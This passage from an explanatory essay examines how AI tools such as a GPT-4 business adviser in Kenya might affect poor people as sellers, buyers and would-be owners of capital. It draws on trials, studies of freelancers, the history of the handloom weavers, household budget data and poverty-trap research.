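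The difference was in what the owners did next. Among struggling owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. A discount can easily reduce profits. If a stallholder buys a drink for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount halves the profit, so the stallholder has to sell twice as many to earn the same.

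Successful owners more often picked ideas that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes some of their choices. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. A car-wash owner introduced a popular new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. The researchers conclude that this kind of AI adviser makes the owner's judgement matter more.

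This explanation is less certain than the split itself. The researchers reached it after seeing the results, by analysing owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Their February 2024 draft instead attributed the split to struggling owners asking about harder problems, such as a shop with hardly any customers left. The later analysis found no clear difference in the questions the two groups asked. The earlier idea is still reasonable, because advice can't fix a drought or a neighbourhood's lack of money, and an owner facing either may spend scarce cash trying.

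The results also differ from those of experiments in which AI helps with one well-defined task. *AI for social good*, Marsheck's review for the research network J-PAL, describes customer support agents in the Philippines and the United States who received suggested replies from a chatbot. The less skilled agents improved most. An agent has to judge one suggested reply to one customer, while a stallholder has to work out which of two dozen suggestions would make money. AI might therefore help a poor person more as an employee with a narrow job than as a stall owner, at least until the advice improves.

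The struggling owners' problem did not seem to be a lack of practice with chatbots. The researchers found no sign that those who already used ChatGPT every week gained more from the adviser than those who did not.

### Stronger models and better training

Free users in late 2026 have much better models than GPT-4. A stronger model might prompt the owner for the cost of a drink before suggesting a discount, and could do the sum above. The owner would still have to tell it that a rival has opened next door or that customers get paid on Fridays. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the adviser is "just a few tweaks away" from probably benefiting the overwhelming majority of owners. He also mentioned some evidence that human coaches can help people use the advice better.

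A 2026 experiment gives some support to the idea that people need help finding uses for AI as well as access to it. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan study, ran the ten-week programme with 515 fast-growing startups and reported it in *Mapping AI into Production*. All the firms received credits for AI models and technical training. A random group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

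The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to get paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, yet they wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff. If people with little money could achieve the same, they would need to raise less before starting.

But the largest gains in revenue went to the top tenth of firms, and a few large gains can raise the average a lot. In an extreme case, if ten firms each earn $1,000 and one of them jumps to $10,000, average revenue becomes 1.9 times what it was, even though the other nine earn no more than before. One startup in the programme went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue, from only four customers. Founders like these already have technical skills, or can learn them quickly, and sell to businesses that can pay, so their results are a poor guide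 to what the same training would do for someone who mends clothes.

Two studies that Marsheck describes involve more ordinary businesses. In one, which is still under way, small and medium-sized Czech firms whose workers learned to use AI increased their profits compared with similar firms. The training consisted of several workshops and supporting materials, according to the trial's registration, *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*. In the other, an AI tool on a Chinese shopping site used new sellers' sales data to choose training materials for them, and they earned more revenue than sellers who got no training. Some or all of that gain may have come from the training itself rather than the AI's choice of materials. But the tool did have sales figures to work from, unlike the Kenyan adviser.

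Several trials with poorer sellers are under way or planned:

- **Uganda.** Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a trial with 332 small-business owners in Kampala. Half of them received an AI mentor designed to help them understand their customers and increase demand, for a year that ended in November 2026. The researchers will measure sales and profits.
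- **Tanzania.** Innovations for Poverty Action is helping to test voice-based training and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 owners of small businesses. The trial's registration, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, mentions food vendors and people who sell their own produce or crafts.
- **Indonesia.** *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* describes a trial with firms that have not registered with the state. It will measure sales, profits and employment, and whether the firms register.
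- **Chile.** Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, plan to test a short online course that teaches record-keeping, marketing and other basics through examples of AI use.

The Ugandan trial is the closest to a repeat of the Kenyan one, but it lasts much longer. If struggling owners in Kampala also lose money, it will be harder to attribute the Kenyan losses to GPT-4 being an old model.

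### Writing a business plan together

Some researchers have given AI tools to people with few resources and watched how they used them. Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi built BizChat, which helps people write business plans, and introduced it in four workshops at a community workspace in Pittsburgh (*Towards Designing for Resilience*, 2026). Lenders and grant-makers often ask for these plans, and a good cook or tailor may not know how to write one. BizChat asks simple questions, accepts spoken answers, takes information from the owner's website and turns it all into the language funders expect.

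Thirty people used the tool, and the researchers interviewed ten of them. A jewellery and clothing designer wrote her first business plan with it and got a place in a fashion week that came with grant funding. Others worried that getting a plan instantly would let them skip the thinking that makes planning useful. Users helped one another correct generic text, replace jargon with their own words and spot claims that only sounded right.

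An applicant can lose a loan because the application contains a wrong price or an invented product. Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, therefore added a feature that links each claim in a plan to what the owner told BizChat. They tried it with 14 people at Maryland workshops whose partners included a public housing authority. Participants compared plans with their neighbours, asked for printed copies, and relied on one another's knowledge to check what they couldn't judge alone.

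Struggling owners in Kenya might have needed that kind of help, since a neighbour who has run a stall for twenty years may know at once that a discount will not bring in more customers. But both studies were small, and neither measured income. They also had no comparison group, so the designer might have got her place without BizChat.

### From business profit to household income

A 15% rise in profit may not end a family's deprivation. A Kenyan owner with the average profit of about $120 a month would earn another $18 a month. In a household of four with no other income, that is an extra 15 cents a day for each person. It could pay for some more food or part of a school fee, but not for a move to a better home. For an owner who makes $15 a month, even doubling the profit would add only 50 cents a day for the whole household.

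None of these studies measured whether households left poverty. Researchers would have to track what the whole family earns, eats and owes for years. Business profit alone can overstate or understate a household's gain. An owner may make $18 more by working an extra hour every evening, or by giving up a part-time job that paid $30. Another may earn no more from the stall but save enough time on paperwork to take on paid work elsewhere. The Kenyan surveys stopped about two months after the owners got the adviser, which is too soon to tell whether any rise in profit lasted and improved their lives.

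The experiments also could not measure what happens when everyone has the same tool. The 322 advised owners were spread across Kenya, so hardly any would have competed with each other for customers. The café owner who rented out gaming accessories may have gained partly because no nearby café did. If every café owner gets the same idea from the same free chatbot, competition may pass much of the gain on to customers.

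## Price competition: gains for buyers, thin margins for sellers

Poor people both sell and buy, so what competition costs them as sellers they may partly get back as buyers.

### How a cost saving reaches the buyer

Suppose a design job takes 10 hours and sells for $200. The designer earns $20 an hour, about what the same person could earn in other work. AI then cuts the job to 2 hours, and the price falls in steps:

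1. The first designers to use AI still charge $200, because clients expect that price. They earn $100 an hour.
2. Other designers get the same AI. One with few clients offers the job for $120, which still pays $60 an hour, and takes work from those who charge $200.
3. People in other trades who earn $20 an hour notice that design pays $60 and start offering it. Each can win clients by charging a little less than the rest.
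4. At $40 a job, design pays $20 an hour again. Nobody gains by entering at a lower price, so the price settles there.

Clients now save $160 a job. The designers are back at $20 an hour, and their only gain is the extra money they earned before the price fell. The AI subscription adds only cents to the cost of each job.

The $20 price depends on what sellers could earn elsewhere. If AI also lets untrained people do the work, and enough of them can earn only $5 an hour in other jobs, the price falls towards $10. Trained designers then have to accept $5 an hour or leave. But a person who earns $1 an hour at a market stall could take 4 hours over the same $10 job and still earn $2.50 an hour. Free entry can therefore help very poor sellers, as long as not too many equally poor people can do the same work.

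### How much more work there is

Cheaper design also attracts more orders. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. The percentages compound over a large fall, so if the elasticity is a constant *e*, cutting the price to a fifth multiplies the number of jobs by 5^*e*. Each job takes a fifth of the time, so total hours are multiplied by 5^*e*/5. The table starts from 100 jobs, 1,000 hours and $20,000 of spending.

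| Elasticity | Jobs bought at $40 | Total hours | Clients' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 224 | 447 | $8,940 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,118 | 2,236 | $44,720 |

With an elasticity of 1, clients buy five times as many jobs and designers work the same total hours. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients buy about 2.2 times as many and designers' total hours fall to about 45% of what they were. A café needs only one logo, however cheap logos get, but it might order a new menu every month if each one cost $40.

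A single designer usually wants to cut prices even when this lowers designers' total earnings. A small discount can win many clients from rivals, even though it brings few new clients to the trade.

The elasticity determines how many hours of work there are but not what an hour pays, because anyone can enter the market. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, when the work more than doubles, newcomers enter until pay falls to $20 an hour. Anyone who had been earning less would still gain.

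### The handloom weavers

British cotton weavers went through something similar two centuries ago. From the 1770s, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but people still wove most of it by hand, often at home. The market for their cloth was growing fast, and entry was easy because a handloom cost a few pounds and a newcomer could learn plain weaving within weeks. Merchants supplied the yarn and paid for each finished piece.

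Cotton handloom weavers' earnings rose at first and then collapsed. George Henry Wood's *The History of Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910) puts their average earnings at about 20 shillings a week in 1806, about 8 in 1820 and about 6 in the early 1830s. Food prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, but by much less. Demand for cloth was strong enough that the number of weavers still grew as their pay fell, reaching roughly 240,000 in the 1820s.

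Power looms eventually destroyed the trade, but much of the fall in pay came before they were common. Edward Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835) counts about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833. Even if each loom in 1820 did the work of three weavers, they would have replaced only about 42,000.

Historians disagree about why pay fell so far. Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), emphasises that the trade was overcrowded because women, children and part-time workers could easily take it up. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), puts more weight on the loss of the customs and laws that had protected weavers. After Parliament refused them a minimum wage in 1808, merchants could cut the rate for each piece, and families wove for longer to make up the loss, which added to the glut of cloth. Robert Allen's *The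 Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018) gives the power loom a larger role. Weavers' high earnings in the good years made the machine worth developing, and its cheaper cloth later set the price that hand weavers had to match.

The dates suggest that crowding and weak bargaining explain more of the fall before 1820, and machines more of what followed. Bythell and Thompson also disagree less than they seem to, because some of the old rules, such as apprenticeships, had protected pay by limiting entry. Such rules help people already in a trade and shut out others who may be poorer.

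The weavers benefited from cheaper cotton clothes, but working families then spent most of their money on food, so the savings could not make up for losing two-thirds of their pay.

### Freelancers since ChatGPT

Online freelancing resembles the design example, because it costs little to enter and clients can compare sellers worldwide. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork, a large website for hiring freelancers. They compared occupations that ChatGPT could easily affect, such as writing, with other occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in the affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month. This implies that they earned roughly 3% less per job, and a record of good work did not protect them from these losses.

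*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found larger effects on the number of jobs. Advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to work that AI could do less easily, and those for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The remaining jobs were slightly more complex and offered slightly higher pay.

That rise in pay doesn't contradict the prediction that prices fall. If clients stop advertising the simplest and cheapest jobs, the average price goes up even if no individual job pays more. Many clients had probably started to do the simple jobs themselves with a chatbot. Sellers find it hard to compete with these clients, who don't need to advertise, build a reputation or make a profit.

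Beginners have the most to lose from this. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) estimated that demand for skills such as writing and translation was 20% to 50% lower than it would otherwise have been. The fall was steepest for short projects, where newcomers often start. Demand for some other skills, such as building chatbots, grew strongly.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for finished images that began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number made without AI fell. Buyers benefited from better and more varied images, but new sellers using AI crowded out artists who did not use it.

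The three freelance studies cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when AI could complete few projects alone. AI agents can now complete a growing share of projects. On those projects, freelancers compete with the cost of running an agent, so the price can fall below what any person would accept. Freelancers also pay platform fees and compete to be seen by clients.

### How much of the value buyers get

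In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value goes to the innovator. He used data on productivity, prices and profits for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When an innovation cuts a firm's costs, the firm can keep the saving as profit above the normal return on its capital, unless competition forces it to lower its prices. By his estimate, innovators keep about 7% of the value at first, and these extra profits shrink by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up. Buyers go on benefiting for much longer, so innovators end up with only about 2.2% of the total value.

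If the people who invent a technology keep about 2% of its value, a seller who uses a chatbot, along with millions of others, should expect to keep very little.

*Want a 200% pay rise?*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, argues that the owners of robots would also have to compete for customers, and so would pass most of the gains on to buyers. It gives the example of Walmart, which it says saves Americans $263 billion a year, while the founder's heirs own about $150 billion. The heirs' fortune is a total rather than a yearly gain, but a 5% return on it would be $7.5 billion a year, or about 3% of what shoppers save, which is close to Nordhaus's estimate. However, the $263 billion figure came from a study that Walmart commissioned.

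Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average, and a firm with a strong patent or few rivals can keep far more. The estimate rests on a simplified model of how extra profits arise and fade, and it leaves out innovators' salaries. The data end in 2001, and competition may have weakened since. *The Rise of Market Power* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that American firms' average markup over the cost of making one more unit rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Other economists find a much smaller rise when they count more of firms' overheads as costs. Nordhaus also did not estimate how buyers' gains are divided between rich and poor.

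Most analyses of automation concentrate on jobs, but the economist Tyler Cowen points out in *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that cheaper output has distributional effects of its own. A person who loses pay to a robot gets some of it back through lower prices. In Africa, mobile phones made it easier to run a business and keep in touch, and few people lost work because of them, since Africa played little part in making phones.

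Cowen expects the gains to be more equal if most of the cost is in software, because an extra copy costs almost nothing, so companies can sell it cheaply to poor people. Each unit of hardware costs money to make. So far AI fits this pattern, since chatbots are free and capable robots are expensive. But unlike phones, AI makes cheaper the writing and design that many people in Kenya, India and the Philippines sell online, so their countries could gain as buyers and lose as sellers.

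### When prices do not fall

Buyers get the whole saving only if enough rivals can enter. Suppose AI saves a washing machine repair firm $30 a job, and the firm is the only one in town. In the simplest textbook model, where the number of customers falls steadily as the price rises, the firm profits most by cutting its price by $15 and keeping the other $15. If *n* competing firms each decide how many jobs to take on, they pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of the saving. Three firms would cut the price by $22.50 and nine by $27. If the three secretly agreed on a price, they would behave like a single firm and cut it by only $15.

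Insulin shows how much price competition can matter to a poor household. Three companies supply nearly all the insulin sold in the United States. *Expenditures and Prices of Antihyperglycemic Medications in the United States* (Hua et al., 2016) found that its average price nearly tripled between 2002 and 2013. Part of the rise came from patients switching to newer types, but a vial costs only a few dollars to make. The companies cut many list prices steeply in 2023 and 2024, under political pressure. If AI had made their factories 10% cheaper to run, patients might have seen little or no change in price.

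The company that supplies the AI could also take the saving. In the design example, AI saves 8 hours of work, worth $160 at $20 an hour. If only one company sold an AI that could do this, it could charge designers almost $160 a job. Clients would still pay about $200, designers would still earn $20 an hour, and the AI company would get nearly all the gain. Competition between several AI companies, along with open-weight models that anyone may host, currently prevents this.

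### What poor households spend their money on

Even where prices fall, poor people gain only if AI makes the things they need cheaper. We can test this with American data on household budgets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025) puts average spending in 2024 at $35,046 for the fifth of households with the lowest incomes. The breakdown below comes mostly from the bureau's annual report by Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, which gives the change in each category in dollars and per cent. Housing, for example, rose by $620, or 4.4%, so it must have reached about $14,700. The transport figure is from FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

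| Category | Approximate spending | Share | What AI might make cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, including energy | $14,700 | 42% | Some repairs and paperwork |
| Food | $5,460 | 16% | Little so far |
| Transport | $5,100 | 15% | Diagnosis of car faults |
| Health care | $3,390 | 10% | Some advice and administration |
| Entertainment | $1,320 | 4% | Much of it |
| Clothing | $1,130 | 3% | Design and alterations |
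| Education | $830 | 2% | Tutoring and materials |
| Everything else | $3,110 | 9% | Varies |

If AI cut the cost of education and entertainment by half, health care by 20% and transport by 5%, the average household in this group would save about $2,000 a year, or 6% of its spending. A 14% rise in housing costs would cancel that saving. The assumption about health care is generous, because about two-thirds of health spending across all American households goes on insurance and only a fifth on medical services. Cheap advice from an AI would therefore save much money only if it also brought down premiums.

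Housing is hard to cut back on. According to FRED, the poorest tenth of households spent an average of $13,295 on it, only about 10% less than the poorest fifth. If other things get cheaper while homes stay scarce, landlords may be able to raise rents.

Low income in a single year is an imperfect measure of poverty. The lowest-income fifth of households spent an average of $37,935 in 2025 but had an average pre-tax income of $18,125, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Some of these households are students, or retired people who live on savings. *Squeezing the Budget* (Javaid and Sun, 2026), a report from the advocacy group National Women's Law Center, avoids part of this problem by covering only working-age households. It also includes child care, which AI has done little to make cheaper. In the lowest-income third of these households, which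 had a median pre-tax income of $26,000, housing, transport, groceries, health care and child care took 95% of income in 2024. That left about $1,300 for everything else, apart from any tax credits. So even if AI made all other goods free, such a household would gain at most about 5% of its income.

That share was 87.5% in 2004. Javaid and Sun acknowledge that the spending data cannot separate higher prices from people buying more. Still, twenty years of cheaper computers, phones and software did not leave these households with more money to spare after paying for the basics.

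The pattern is similar in Britain. The poorest fifth of households spent £407.30 a week in the year to March 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Judging by the changes the ONS reports, about a quarter of this went on rent, energy and other housing costs (about 8% on energy alone) and around a sixth on food. These figures exclude council tax and mortgage payments, so the full cost of housing is higher.

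Food matters even more in poorer countries. Using surveys from 13 countries, Banerjee and Duflo (2007) found in *The Economic Lives of the Poor* that rural households living on less than a dollar a day per person typically spent 56% to 78% of their budget on food. For them, an AI forecast that improves the harvest could be worth more than free logos and lessons.

Budget shares understate one kind of gain because they record only what people already buy. A tenant who has never been able to afford a lawyer spends nothing on legal advice, so a free letter about a leaking roof saves no money, but it may get the roof fixed. Similarly, free tutoring may help a child who has never had a tutor. These could be among the largest benefits of AI for poor people, though they don't provide money for rent.

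For most poor American households, prices currently matter far more than business income. FRED's *Income Before Taxes* (2025) gives the lowest fifth's average income from self-employment as $299 in 2024. The average household in this group would gain less from doubling that income than from a 1% fall in the price of everything it buys, which would save it $350. The $299 average is low mainly because most of these households have no business, and some that do lose money on it.

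## Start-up capital and access to machines

Few poor households have a business, perhaps partly because they cannot pay to start one. They face a *capital barrier* when a project would make a profit but they cannot save or borrow enough to begin, or could not bear the loss if it failed.

Suppose a $300 set of tools would last a repairer two years and add $30 a month to profit. The tools would bring in $720, but a repairer whose family spends all its income on food and rent can't save $300 to buy them. If the tools added only $10 a month, they would bring in $240, which is less than they cost, and a loan to buy them would leave the repairer worse off. Lack of savings is probably the obstacle if someone with the same skill and plenty of savings would buy the tools.

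Risk can stop even a project that passes this test. If there is a one-in-four chance that the tools earn nothing, they still bring in $540 on average, $240 more than they cost. An investor who backed twenty such repairers could expect to make a profit, but a single repairer who loses $300 may fall behind on the rent.

### Whether poverty keeps people poor

A *poverty trap* exists when being poor keeps a household poor. In the version relevant here, households above some level of assets accumulate more, and those below it lose assets. A household with productive assets worth *K*, such as tools and animals, will own *sAf*(*K*) + (1 − *δ*)*K* a year later, where *Af*(*K*) is what it earns with the assets, *s* is the share of earnings it saves, and *δ* is the share of the assets that wears out or dies.

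For example, let *δ* be 10%. A household with $300 of assets loses $30 a year, so if it saves only $20, it ends up with $290. A household with $600 loses $60, but if its better equipment lets it save $90, it ends up with $630. Savings exactly replace losses at a threshold somewhere between the two. A gift large enough to move a household past this threshold could have a permanent effect, while the effect of a smaller gift would fade. The threshold exists only if savings rise faster than assets over some range, for instance because a useful machine can't be bought in pieces.

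In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues looked for such a threshold in rural Bangladesh. In 2007 the development organisation BRAC offered the poorest women in randomly chosen areas a productive asset worth about $490 (adjusted for local prices), along with training and temporary help with living costs. Of these women, 91% chose a cow. The researchers surveyed 6,000 poor households until 2018. About half of these households had received the asset in 2007.

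Households with less than about $504 in assets after the gift, including the cow, lost 14% of them on average over the next four years. Those above that level, about two-thirds of the recipients, gained 16%, and the gap between the groups had widened by 2018. Balboni and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a cow is profitable only with a cart to take milk to market or a shed to keep the animal in. The women could not borrow for these things, and nobody rented out a cart for one day a week. Almost all the women (98%) worked only for wages. The researchers estimate that 90% of the women would have done best by specialising in livestock if they had owned as much as their richer neighbours, so lack of ability explained little of their poverty.

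The dispute arises because BRAC's areas were chosen at random, but what each household already owned was not random. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, found no threshold in seven similar programmes. The first of their two objections to the Bangladeshi result is that it depends on how the original study took logarithms of assets, since some households had no assets and zero has no logarithm. If one household falls from 10,000 taka to nothing and another rises from 10,000 to 25,000, their average wealth grows by 25%, but the average of the logarithms falls. Measured in taka, average assets grew at every starting level.

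The second objection is that the households above the threshold may have done better because they lived in more prosperous places. The researchers valued each cow at its local price, and nearly half the households lived where a cow alone cost more than the threshold. Among households that owned nothing beforehand, local cow prices alone put 769 above the threshold and 780 below it.

In reply, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) argue in a note, also titled *Why do people stay poor?*, that results measured in taka describe the average household, while results in logarithms describe the typical one. They argue that no average curve can settle whether there is a trap when households differ, and that the lasting divergence suggests at least some were trapped. Jee reaches a similar conclusion in *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, using 27 randomised programmes in 17 countries. The average household's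 assets showed signs of a trap in 60% of the programmes, but on average only about a quarter of the households in a programme were trapped.

A trial in southern Egypt varied the size of the gift at random, which avoids the problem of comparing richer with poorer recipients. In *How Big Does a "Big Push" Need to Be?*, Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026) assigned 3,469 poor households to receive assets worth about $700, assets worth half as much with about half of most other support, or nothing. After 40 months, assets had risen by 13,161 Egyptian pounds with the full gift and 8,156 with the half gift, compared with an average of 6,654 among households that got neither. Monthly consumption rose by 4% to 5% with either gift. Assets did not grow faster after the larger gift, although they should have if it had carried more people past a threshold.

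But even the full gift was too small to buy a cow in Egypt, so a threshold at that level could have gone undetected. Smaller programmes do not always work either. IFPRI's *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?* (2026) reports that one in Ethiopia modestly raised savings and income from livestock but produced no lasting improvement in consumption or food security.

The case for giving poor people productive assets doesn't depend on this dispute. Karlan and colleagues confirm that the Bangladeshi programme substantially raised average assets, income and consumption. But people who escape a trap may still be poor. David McKenzie points out in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that households above the threshold were heading for only about $800 of assets, against $410 for those below. He also doubts that a single threshold can explain much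 poverty outside remote villages, because most places offer many kinds of work that need different amounts of capital.

### Cash grants and small loans

Experiments suggest that many existing small firms could make good use of more capital. In *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008) gave randomly chosen Sri Lankan firms cash or equipment and estimated that each extra $100 of capital earned about $5 a month, a return far above market interest rates. Women's firms showed no positive return. The researchers later found that these one-off transfers had lasting effects, according to J-PAL's *Offering Cash and In-Kind Transfers to Grow and Sustain Microenterprises*.

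High returns on small sums are evidence of a capital barrier but also a reason to doubt that it traps people permanently, as the Innovation Growth Lab notes in its summary of the trial. At 5% a month, an owner who reinvested every gain would double $100 in a little over 14 months. A shopkeeper can do this because stock can be bought in small amounts, such as one more sack of rice. The Bangladeshi women could not build up gradually in this way because they had to buy a whole cow at once.

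Returns also vary widely between people. In Amravati, India, researchers gave $100 to a random third of the business owners in 1,345 households, after asking neighbours who would use the money best. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) estimates an average return of 9.4% a month, but 24% to 30% a month for owners whom their neighbours ranked in the top third. In a 2020 draft, Hussam and colleagues could not rule out a return of zero for everyone else. Masetto and Ubfal reproduced the main findings in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*.

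The neighbours' rankings became about a third less accurate when they influenced who got a grant, because people favoured friends and family. Small payments for accurate answers largely solved this, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*. The same $100 is worth much more to some owners than to others, just as the Kenyan adviser helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones.

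Small loans have helped less than such high returns would suggest. Microfinance institutions lent to over 139 million households in 2018, but J-PAL describes the average impact of traditional microcredit as limited. In *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (2015), Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman reviewed studies from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco and found that the loans brought modest benefits but did not transform borrowers' lives. In the Indian study, a lender opened branches in a random half of 104 neighbourhoods in Hyderabad. Balboni and colleagues report that businesses there had grown six years later, but only among the 30% of households that already had one before the lender arrived.

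Repayment terms may explain part of the difference between grants and loans. On a $100 loan at 2% interest a month, repaid over a year, the borrower owes about $9.50 a month. If the investment earns $5 a month, the borrower has to find the other $4.50 elsewhere, even though the investment earns more than the interest. Many loans also pay for weddings, medicine or school fees instead of investment. First loans are often too small to buy equipment. Balboni and colleagues estimate that BRAC's usual first loans of $100 to $200 would carry fewer than 20% of the poorest households past their threshold.

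### Starting three businesses with AI

AI reduces the start-up capital a person needs only where that money would have paid for know-how. The table compares three businesses, using invented but plausible costs, and assumes that AI replaces three-quarters of the training and expert help.

| Cost of starting | Bookkeeping service | Phone-repair stall | Automated workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and expert help | $1,500 | $400 | $4,000 |
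| Equipment | $400 | $300 | $45,000 |
| Parts or materials | $0 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Premises and finding customers | $100 | $300 | $7,000 |
| Total without AI | $2,000 | $1,400 | $60,000 |
| Total with AI | $875 | $1,100 | $57,000 |
| Reduction | 56% | 21% | 5% |

The workshop has a computer-controlled mill and a robot arm to load it. AI saves its founder the most money, $3,000, by writing the machine's instructions and explaining how to set it up. But it makes the least difference to whether a poor person can open the business. The average owner in the Kenyan trial made a profit of about $120 a month. Starting the bookkeeping service would take seven months of that profit, and starting the workshop would take about 40 years of it. The Chinese business registers fit this pattern, since the extra firms after ChatGPT's release had little capital and there was no increase in manufacturing firms.

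AI may therefore weaken poverty traps by adding kinds of work that need little capital. A woman who can't afford a cow and a cart might be able to use AI to keep accounts for people who own them, if she can read and has a phone or a laptop. She also takes less risk, because she buys AI a fraction of a cent at a time and can stop if no customers come.

A barrier that keeps poor people out of a business also protects the income of people already in it. Once anyone with a laptop can offer bookkeeping, competition will push its price down. A workshop may stay more profitable than bookkeeping because few people can afford one.

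One advantage of investing in machines rather than training is that a lender can repossess a mill, but not an accounting course, if the borrower stops paying. Even so, the borrower would need $9,000 up front if the lender asked for a 20% deposit on the workshop's equipment.

### Where large owners have the advantage

With *economies of scale*, unlike constant returns to scale, the cost of each unit falls as output grows. If the workshop's $45,000 of equipment lasts five years, it costs $9,000 a year whether or not it is busy. That comes to $3 a part for an owner who sells 3,000 parts a year, and 30 cents for one who sells 30,000. Automation increases the larger owner's advantage because a robot can load the mill all night, while a small owner may not have enough orders to keep the mill busy.

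Larger equipment also often costs less per unit of capacity. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb that the cost of tanks and similar equipment rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, so doubling the capacity adds about 52% to the cost. A factory with twenty mills can also employ its own technician and keep working when one mill breaks down, whereas a workshop with one mill has to stop.

These advantages are small in bookkeeping, where a self-employed person pays the same price per token as a company with a hundred staff, apart from any bulk discount. They are also small in repair, where every job is different and the customer lives nearby. Small makers can compete in one-off parts for the same reason, as with the discontinued cooker knob. But food, clothing, medicines and building materials, the goods that poor people most need to be cheap, come mostly from large plants.

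### If only some people save

Even without economies of scale, ownership of machines can become concentrated if only some people save. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) models an economy in which firms combine traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, with labour from people or robots. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so a small workshop would be as efficient as a big factory. Only capitalists save, along with skilled workers in the versions that include them. Other workers spend everything they earn, so the savers own all the robots and receive all the income from them.

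The result depends on how easily robots can replace people. The *elasticity of substitution* between robots and workers is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of robots to workers when robots become 1% cheaper relative to workers. Better robots lower wages at first if this elasticity is greater than *σ*/*θ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and labour, both human and robot, and *θ* is traditional capital's share of costs. The researchers set *σ* at 0.5 and *θ* at 0.35, so wages fall at first if the elasticity between robots and workers is above about 1.4. They knew of no direct estimates of this elasticity, but calculated a value of about 2.1 from historical data. They run the model with values of 2.5 and above.

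In their fairly optimistic case, the elasticity is 2.5 and robots gradually become three times as productive. The model then works through these steps:

1. Robots compete with workers, and wages fall.
2. Robots earn high returns, so capitalists buy more of them and for a while invest less in traditional capital, which lowers wages further.
3. The growing number of robots makes buildings and ordinary machines more valuable, so investment in them recovers. This raises the demand for human workers.
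4. Wages pass their starting level after about twenty years and end up 24% higher, while output ends up 71% higher. Labour's share of income falls from 61% to 44%.

People who are poor when the change begins could spend half their working lives on lower pay. If robots can replace workers perfectly, wages never recover and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' wages end up 26% to 56% lower and their share of income falls from 31% to between 8% and 18%, while skilled workers' wages rise by 56% to 157%.

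The concentration of ownership follows from the assumption about saving. If workers bought robots or shares in them, they would receive part of the income that replaced their wages. The assumption is too strong for workers in general but close to the truth for poor ones. The American households that Javaid and Sun describe, with a median income of $26,000, had about $1,300 a year left after paying for basics. If such a household invested all of it for twenty years at 5% above inflation, it would have about $43,000, which would yield roughly $2,150 a year. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2016), in *Robots, Growth, and Inequality*, estimated that low-skilled wages would fall by 40% over fifty years. If all of the household's income came from such wages, it would lose $10,400 a year, nearly five times what its savings would bring in.

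### Cheaper, rented and shared machines

Cheaper machines would help people start a workshop, but they would also help rivals with more money. If the price of the workshop's equipment fell by 20% a year, it would cost less than $5,000 after ten years. Some household robots already sell for under $2,000, although they can't yet do much paid work. But a rival who spends $45,000 in ten years' time will have far better machines, and that rival's costs will set the price of the parts. In the model, cheaper robots also lower wages at first, so poor people could save less just as the machines became affordable.

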